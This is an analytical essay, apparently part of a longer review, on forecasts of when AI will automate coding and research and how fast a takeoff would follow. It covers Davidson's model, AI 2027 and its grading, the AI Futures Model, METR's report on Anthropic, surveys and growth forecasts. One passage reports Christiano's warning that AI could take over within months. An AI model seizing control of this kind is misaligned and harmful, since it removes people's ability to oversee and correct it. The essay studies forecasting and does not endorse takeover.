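Davidson's 2023 model uses the same framework but doesn't assume steady progress. Algorithms and chips improve faster when companies spend more on research, and AI does part of that research before it can do all of it. His best guess was that AI able to automate all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to automate 20 percent of them. Crossing that gap takes almost six years if effective compute grows fivefold a year, and two years if it grows 100-fold. In his simulations, AI's help with research made the crossing about two and a half times as fast.

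The table gives Davidson's chances for the length of takeoff, from 20 to 100 percent of tasks, assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2100.

| Takeoff shorter than | All cognitive tasks, 10^36 operations | All cognitive tasks, 10^31 operations | AI research tasks only, 10^36 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25 percent | 40 percent | 10 percent |
| 3 years | 50 percent | 70 percent | 30 percent |
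| 10 years | 80 percent | 90 percent | 70 percent |

A lower training requirement makes takeoff faster as well as earlier. If full automation is very hard, AI will probably manage the easier tasks long before the rest. Companies may also be using most of the world's chips for AI by the time it can do the rest, which leaves less room to scale up quickly. Anyone who expects human-level AI soon but a slow takeoff has to reject some of this reasoning.

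The last column shows slower takeoffs because it measures them from an earlier point. Davidson expected AI to automate a fifth of AI research before it could automate a fifth of the whole economy's cognitive work. He also expected less than a year between human-level AI and superintelligence, unless people chose to go slower.

With Davidson's settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and with newer data the same model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. *GATE*, which takes its training requirement from the same method, gives 2034.

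### What AI 2027 predicted

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a forecast written as a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. The company fully automates coding at the start of 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year.

The title "AI 2027" misled many readers. Its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year (the mode), but their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. The mode and median can easily differ. Suppose a forecaster gives 5 percent to the years before 2027, 18 percent to 2027, 14 to 2028, 11 to 2029, 9 to 2030, and less to each later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, because that is when the cumulative probability first passes 50 percent.

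Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time, which can also make a scenario too fast. A project might have five steps, each with a 70 percent chance of taking 4 months and a 30 percent chance of taking 16. A writer who always picks the most likely next step would have the project finish in 20 months. But the chance that all five steps take 4 months is only 17 percent, and the most likely total is 32 months.

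The scenario could be graded because it gave many specific numbers. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July, they had raised their estimate to about 75 percent based on more data.

In the scenario, takeoff starts 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, it would start after 32 months and end after 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 percent, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so in February they put takeoff later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

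The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the best score was predicted to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5. Progress on METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can complete, was either 104 or 66 percent of the predicted pace. The lower figure uses the originally published curve, which contained an error.

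The result also depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, but averaging over individual predictions would have given 75 percent in February. The speed-up of AI research was well behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. An intelligence explosion depends far more on that speed-up than on OpenAI's revenue, so the average was weak evidence of when takeoff would start.

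### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group behind the scenario replaced its forecasting model. With median settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, and the new one predicted 2032. Most of the change came from a different way of modelling how much AI speeds up research before research is fully automated, which moved the date by more than all the new evidence since April.

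The AI Futures Model has three stages, which share the same equations.

1. **Automating coding.** Computing power, human researchers and AI's own help raise effective compute until it reaches the level for an Automated Coder, at which a company would sooner lose its engineers than its AI.
2. **Automating research judgment.** The group calls this "taste", and it means choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher. It goes faster if AI's judgment is already good when coding is automated, and slower if chips for experiments are scarce.
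3. **The explosion.** AI now does all the research. If its judgment improves faster than good ideas run out, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without more chips. Otherwise progress fades until the company gets more of them.

Some simulated takeoffs last a few months, while others stall before superintelligence. In December Lifland gave superintelligence a 30 percent chance of following an Automated Coder within one year and a 60 percent chance within three. The model's own figures were 26 and 43 percent. He raised the three-year figure mostly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip research, chip production and the rest of the economy.

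#### Time horizon as an input

At first, the group used METR's time horizon to work out how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. This requires guessing how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a company's engineers. The table starts from a hypothetical AI that can reliably complete one-hour tasks and shows how many months it would take to reach three possible requirements. In the last column, the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

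| Task length required | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doublings that get shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month (167 hours) | 41 | 30 | 22 |
| 1 working year (2,000 hours) | 60 | 44 | 27 |
| 3 working years (6,000 hours) | 69 | 50 | 29 |

In April 2026 Kokotajlo changed his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the required task length from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Together, these changes shorten the forecast in the table by about two years. The new doubling time followed from new data, while the new task length reflected a change of opinion about what the data meant. The required length could be even shorter, since *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* (2025) suggests that AI with a horizon of a month or less might already speed up research enormously if companies organized its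 work well.

The last column matters because AI that can do tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, so doubling times should eventually get shorter, though nobody knows when this will begin.

The horizon also depends on which tasks one measures. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a far bigger shortfall. At an 80 percent success rate, his estimates of METR's horizon from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

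This disagreement comes partly from method, since Redwood's 20-fold figure is for a 50 percent success rate and Naam had to infer METR's horizon. A constant gap wouldn't matter much if forecasters set the requirement in terms of METR's tasks. If they set it in terms of real work, a 33-fold gap amounts to five doublings, or 20 months at the faster pace. A growing gap would be worse, because METR's trend would exaggerate progress on real work. Naam finds the gap is growing, whereas Redwood sees no rapid growth.

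#### Coding uplift and revenue

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) added two other ways to set the level. They prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would have an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If an Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 instead of 20, it arrives less than four months later. The guessed level therefore affects the date much less than it does in forecasts based on time horizons.

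But the forecast depends heavily on the starting uplift. METR's troubled second trial found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low. Starting from 1.2 delays the Automated Coder by about a year, and starting from 1.04 by nearly two. The doubling time is just as uncertain. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means that uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend. Using 3.5 months instead of Kokotajlo's five moves the date from May 2028 to November 2027. Staff probably exaggerate how much AI helps them, but that would distort the doubling time only if they exaggerated more in one survey than in the other.

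The other new input is revenue. A leading AI company's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group extrapolates this trend to the revenue it would expect of a company with an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the values for all three methods and they share the same projections of computing power. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

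### How the medians moved

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early to mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

The last row is for a harder milestone, so the November change was larger than it appears from the dates alone. Before that change, even Kokotajlo gave only a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The AI Futures Project attributed the April change mainly to faster progress in coding than it had expected. It described the August change as slight, but thought its modelling and evidence had noticeably improved.

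Medians also don't show how unsure the forecasters were. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90 percent chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland's 90 percent date was October 2070. Halstead's median was January 2029, but his 90 percent date was January 2050. All three used the same model with their own settings.

All of them adjusted the model's output before publishing their forecasts. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown errors in the model and for shortages of training data. Halstead lowered the model's 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 percent. For the next stage, he set limits by hand on how long some of the simulated takeoffs could last, because the model leaves out faster chip research and may miss steps that can't be hurried. These corrections are reasonable, but they make the forecasts partly personal opinion.

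### The November update

The largest revision came from METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

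The group estimates that this puts the AI-driven speed-up of research five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August it had judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. Both estimates could be true, because the August figure averages many kinds of progress. But the research speed-up had been among the measures furthest behind, so METR's report led the group to reverse its view of the measure that matters most for an explosion.

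Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgment | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues without speeding up |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 | Growth stays exponential and the reports are accurate |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | Anthropic's ratings are accurate and the trend continues |
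| Extend the growth in uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 | Each point keeps adding more than the last |
| Davidson's toy model | During 2027 | Better software alone can sustain an explosion |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | The 1.7 figure and the rest of the model are right |

Most of the simple extrapolations leave out further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research, so their dates could be too late. The dates could also be too early if there are errors in the company's own ratings and reports.

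The last method starts with many simulated futures and discards those that don't match the 1.7-fold speed-up in November. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% of the runs would remain. Lifland and colleagues also tried keeping only the runs that had both this speed-up and a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. Those runs accelerate more slowly, so they gave later dates.

Relying on the few runs that survive is a problem because an observation that was very unlikely under a model is also evidence that the model is wrong. If it is wrong, its remaining runs may be wrong about the future too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

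In the typical surviving run, AI already had the research judgment of a median researcher in September 2026. The evidence for this is mixed. In August Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research questions with checkable answers. But in *TASTE*, AI did much worse than people at choosing between safety proposals. If *TASTE* is the better guide to everyday research, the surviving runs set AI's starting research judgment too high.

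### How much depends on one report

The group says METR's report is the biggest reason for its new forecast. The group's figure of 1.7 is close to 2^0.8, or 1.74, which is the result if the overall pace doubles and AI accounts for 80 percent of the doubling. If the overall acceleration is only 1.3, which METR would not find surprising, the same calculation gives 1.2. If AI accounts for half of a doubling, as Tadepalli's argument about computing power for experiments would allow, the result is 1.4.

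The more often a surprising report would be wrong, the less it should move a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gave a 4 percent chance to a speed-up this large, and METR would detect a real one 80 percent of the time. If METR would also report one in 10 percent of the cases where none existed, its report should raise the forecaster's estimate to 25 percent. If that error rate is only 2 percent, the estimate should rise to more than 60 percent. Outsiders can't estimate the error rate well, because Anthropic kept most of METR's best evidence private.

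Several of the extrapolations also rely on Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. A forecaster who doubted the report could still accept that progress has been fast, since the August medians were already moving earlier without it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below half and warns that small differences in acceleration can greatly change the date.

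The 35 to 65 percent chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 depends on a further step, from AI research ability to general ability. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR studied only AI research. An AI that does such research better than anyone might still lack the data to master medicine, law or management, and people who expect superintelligence much later often give this as their reason. METR's findings shouldn't change their minds on that point. The AI Futures Model is little help either, because its developers call its conversion of research ability into general ability very rough. The forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is therefore better supported than the forecast of Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the end of that year.

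### What a slowdown would change

All the November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so they describe what would happen if companies went as fast as the technology permits. Until August, the group's documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, but some forecasters had assumed there would be none. Someone who accepts a 50 percent chance of reaching a milestone by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, but sees a 20 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past 2027, would forecast 40 percent overall.

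A delay has to be large to matter in the model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed a training run by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calculates that this postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the company can still find better algorithms and use them later.

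Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model for AI research, and Anthropic will try 14 days. Each wait keeps the best AI out of the feedback loop for a while, and the effects add up because the wait repeats with every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the group's model to extend the calculation to superintelligence.

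| Measure | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months later (60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months later (60 to 90 days) | 126 days later |

The first two columns are Lifland's medians. For the longer wait, he generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two, but in this forecasting model a 60-day wait gains about four months.

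## Judge forecasts made by people, and their record

People have to choose the assumptions in a forecasting model, and many of the dates in public debate come from judgement alone. Readers can't check a forecast based on judgement step by step, but they can find out what question the forecasters answered, when they answered it, and how their earlier forecasts turned out.

The question being forecast matters because people use "timelines" to mean many things. Mowshowitz lists the time until AI has some particular ability, until it changes the physical world, until it takes over AI research, until human decisions can no longer alter the outcome, until AI is visibly in charge, and until everyone is dead.

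### AI researchers

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected answers from 2,778 of them in October 2023. One question was when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another was when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation. Both were about what is feasible, whether or not businesses adopt it. The table gives the combined answers from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

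| What machines can do | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 50 percent date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The 50 percent dates for machines doing every task (2047) and every job (2116) are 69 years apart. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every job, and a consistent forecaster would not put the jobs later. Perhaps people asked about jobs picture a specific worker, such as a surgeon or a plumber, while "every task" stays abstract. Neither date is a firm estimate, and anyone who quotes 2047 should also quote 2116.

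*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes the gap look more reasonable than it is by describing the first question as being about machines that can do the work of most professions as well as a typical human. AI Impacts used a much harder test.

The form of the question also affects the answers. AI Impacts asks some researchers for the year in which the chance reaches 50 percent, and others for the chance by a given year. Someone who answers 2050 to the first question might say 30 percent when asked for the chance by 2050.

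Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts fit a probability distribution to each researcher's few answers and combine these into one curve, and that both steps involve judgement calls. For example, if three researchers put the chance of reaching an AI milestone by 2040 at 90, 20 and 10 percent, the combined forecast is 40 percent using the mean but 20 percent using the median.

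The date by which researchers gave AI a 50 percent chance of being able to do every task barely moved at first. It went from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in the first analysis of the 2022 survey, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). It then moved more than a decade earlier in the single year after ChatGPT appeared. The researchers were probably never very confident in a forecast that changed so much so quickly. The newest round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, reports that advanced AI is coming "sooner than we thought", but the researchers answered it in December 2024, before most of the progress described in this section.

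### Platforms and expert panels

Anyone can enter a forecast on the platform Metaculus and revise it later. In January 2026 the Metaculus forecast for "strong AGI" was 2033, according to *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), an essay from FAI, a Washington think tank. The Metaculus question requires, among other things, a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. An AI could do all the world's office work and still fail that test, and an AI that passed might be no better than the top experts in most fields. The forecast date could therefore be earlier or later than the arrival of superintelligence.

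For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asks narrower questions, collecting monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18 percent of US working hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time, and to use 7 percent of US electricity, about seven times its share at the time. The median expert also gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. An important advantage of these forecasts is that people can later check whether they were right.

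The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its expert panel what share of the panel would later say that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, but at first it misreported the answers as the chances of each outcome. According to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised the report after a reader explained the mistake. An expert who was certain of slow progress but expected a fifth of the panel to disagree would answer 20 percent for the other outcomes combined, while believing they had no chance of happening.

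A pilot study in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) addresses takeoff more directly. Forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20 percent among specialists in forecasting AI and 8 percent among superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent record on other subjects. The estimate (presumably the superforecasters') rose to 18 percent on the assumption that AI would outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

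Those chances already look low. Making six years' progress in two requires three times the earlier pace. Epoch AI found a near-doubling of the pace in 2024, and METR found a later speed-up of 1.9 times at Anthropic and 1.4 times across all developers. Multiplied together, these give roughly 3.6 times the earlier pace at Anthropic and 2.7 times across all developers. An event that superforecasters gave a one-in-twelve chance may therefore be under way, though the periods don't match exactly and the pace would have to last for two years.

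### Company leaders, and the revisions of November 2026

Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Company leaders see unreleased models, but their predictions also help them raise money. They rarely give a probability or say exactly what would count as AGI, so their forecasts are hard to prove wrong.

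In November 2026 several well-known forecasters moved their forecasts to earlier dates. The forecasting group Sentinel had expected superhuman AI in 2031 and now expects it in about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). The podcaster Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano, long the best-known advocate of a gradual takeoff, said that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until safety work catches up.

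Sentinel and Patel gave dates by which they expect something to happen, whereas Christiano described a danger he considers possible. These statements are not independent. Mowshowitz describes the wave of revisions as a response to METR's report on Anthropic, so if that report overstates the speed-up, many of the new dates are wrong for the same reason. He also thinks many people were catching up on evidence they had ignored, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their pace for months. He agrees with the direction of the revisions but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

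Not everyone changed their forecast. Tadepalli still doesn't expect superintelligence in 2027, because METR's evidence covers only AI research. Other sceptics accept rapid progress in AI but doubt its economic effect. FAI's essay predicts only a modest improvement in the median American's living standard through 2035, as measured by output per person, partly because most of AI's benefits may come as cheap services that add little to measured output.

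### Growth forecasts

Cunningham compiled 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth, published between March 2023 and September 2025. Most look about ten years ahead. The table shows six of them.

| Forecast | Growth a year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | 0.15 points extra | Companies eventually automate 23 percent of the tasks AI could affect; no new products |
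| International Monetary Fund, 2025, for Europe | 0.2 points extra | Acemoglu's method, applied over five years |
| OECD, 2025, for the most exposed rich countries | 0.4 to 1.3 points extra | Gains depend on how widely businesses adopt AI |
| Bank for International Settlements, 2024 | 2.5 points extra | AI raises productivity growth by 1.5 points |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | About 18 percent in total | Machines learn to do every task within 20 years |
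| Epoch AI's *GATE*, 2025 | 30 percent in total by 2035 | The model's default settings |

Twelve of the 14 forecasts are below 3 points, and the other two are 18 or higher. The median of all 14 is about 0.7. The gap exists because the low forecasts assume that AI makes some existing work cheaper, while the two high ones describe economies in which machines take over nearly everything. An average of all 14 would therefore not represent either group.

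The compilation calls its main column "excess growth", but the two highest figures are total growth rates, so adding them to ordinary growth would count ordinary growth twice. Both figures are also model results that depend on particular assumptions. *GATE*'s lead author, Ege Erdil, said he did not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

The low forecasts agree partly because they share inputs. The International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank both used Acemoglu's method, and Penn Wharton used the same 23 percent for the share of tasks that companies would automate. The Bank for International Settlements took its 1.5 points from earlier forecasts, including the one by Goldman Sachs. The 14 forecasts therefore provide much less evidence than 14 independent ones would.

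In the newest survey of economists, from March 2026, Karger and colleagues asked academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public about the US economy. The median forecast in all five groups was growth of 2.5 percent a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run.

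InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that the economists gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, which would mean AI that can do tasks that now take skilled people days. They gave the rapid scenario alone a 14 percent chance.

The November revisions would have little effect on the economists' growth forecasts. If they expect growth of 3.5 percent with rapid progress and 2.5 percent overall, their forecast without rapid progress must be about 2.3 percent (medians don't average exactly). An economist who raised the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 50 percent would therefore raise the growth forecast only from 2.5 to 2.9 percent. To forecast 10 percent, the economist would have to change their view of how much rapid AI progress would raise growth.

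Technologists have made much bolder predictions. A January 2026 FAI essay quotes two of them. Elon Musk expected double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and thought triple-digit growth possible in about five years, while an OpenAI employee known as Roon guessed that US growth would exceed 5 percent in 2027. The essay compares both with a simple statistical model of US growth since late 2020. A single quarter at an annual rate of 10 percent would fall far outside the model's normal range, but a quarter at 5 percent would not. Roon could therefore be right even if AI had not changed the economy's long-run growth.

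### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the results up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that what leaders promised within six months happened within six to 18 months.

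| Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem around 2054 | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Most forecasters | AI completes three-hour tasks 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
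| Most forecasters | AI assists with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7 percent |
| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Todd | 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September |
| Todd | 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |

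The largest errors were in mathematics. The researchers were wrong by about 28 years, and Todd had given a 7 percent chance of a solution by December 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd attributes part of the error to the way benchmark scores rise. A score that goes from 2 to 4 percent has doubled, and if it keeps doubling it will reach 8, 16 and then 32 percent. A forecaster who assumes it will keep gaining two percentage points would expect 6, 8 and 10.

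Not every forecast was too low. Todd expected leading companies to have $225 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, which now looks too high. Forecasts for 2025 from a different survey were often close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40 percent for FrontierMath, where the best score was 40.7. The forecasters were further off on simple computer tasks (60 percent against 72.6) and on Cybench, a test of hacking skills (62 against 82). A survey's results can depend as much on who answers it as on its questions. Todd was more optimistic than most of the institute's panel, yet he expected a lower FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 than these forecasters had expected for 2025.

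AI researchers also did better over a longer period. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 2016 survey, in which 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged that overall they had been "just right". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that AI researchers may be too optimistic about their own field, but their 2054 date for the mathematics problem was too pessimistic.

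The boldest forecasters, by contrast, overestimated progress in 2025. It fell behind *AI 2027*, and Lifland moved his dates later. By August 2026 he had moved them earlier again, so it would have been a mistake to take the 2025 revision as evidence that AI was slowing down.

Forecasters also tend to be too sure of themselves. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90 percent confident would contain the right answer in 2027. On one question, about a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no result could fall within more than half of them. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question.

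### Kurzweil on growth

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted for decades that AI will match humans by the late 2020s, a date that once seemed absurd to many people but no longer does. His record on economic growth is much worse. In a January 2001 essay, he argued that within a year the US economy would be able to grow faster than 3.5 percent annually. FAI found that growth exceeded 3.5 percent in only two years from 2002 to 2024: 2004, during the housing boom, and 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil also expected recessions to be shallow and short, but about seven years later the US entered its worst recession since the Great Depression.

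In his 2024 book, Kurzweil argues that the growth is real but official statistics miss it because so many digital services are free. He values the time Americans spent on Facebook in 2020 at the minimum wage and gets $287 billion, far more than the company's revenue.

But this explains little of the shortfall. US output was about $21 trillion that year, so Kurzweil's figure is about 1.4 percent of it. If all this value had appeared over the previous 15 years, it would have added less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. Even his estimate for all social media, more than $1 trillion, would have added about 0.3 points a year, which would still have left growth of around 2 percent well below 3.5 percent.

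### From benchmarks to larger claims

Todd's results differ too much to show how far other forecast dates should move forward. He began making formal forecasts for the institute's panel in August 2025. His forecast for the length of task AI could complete by the end of 2026 is about right so far. But AI nearly reached the FrontierMath score he expected in 2030 after 13 months, about a fifth of the time he had allowed. Correcting Metaculus's date by the first result would leave it at 2033, while correcting it by the second would move it to about the middle of 2027.

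The many underestimates also come partly from one repeated mistake. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so Todd often chose numbers halfway between the old pace and the new one. The new pace continued, and forecasts on several tests were too low for the same reason. He had corrected for this by the end of 2025. If a forecast already assumes the faster pace, moving it to an earlier date would correct for the same error twice.

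Benchmarks also cover only some of the skills that superintelligence requires. FrontierMath problems have answers that a computer can check, and AI has improved fastest at that kind of work. Correctly predicting the rise in FrontierMath scores is therefore useful evidence that a forecaster can judge when AI will automate coding or mathematics, but much weaker evidence that they can judge when it will run a hospital or choose a research programme better than the best people.

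Todd and most other forecasters underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks but correctly expected little effect on output and employment by now. Economists who forecast ordinary growth have also been right so far. But most people who expect explosive growth expected little change by 2026 too, so the economists' success is only weak evidence about what will happen once AI can do most jobs.
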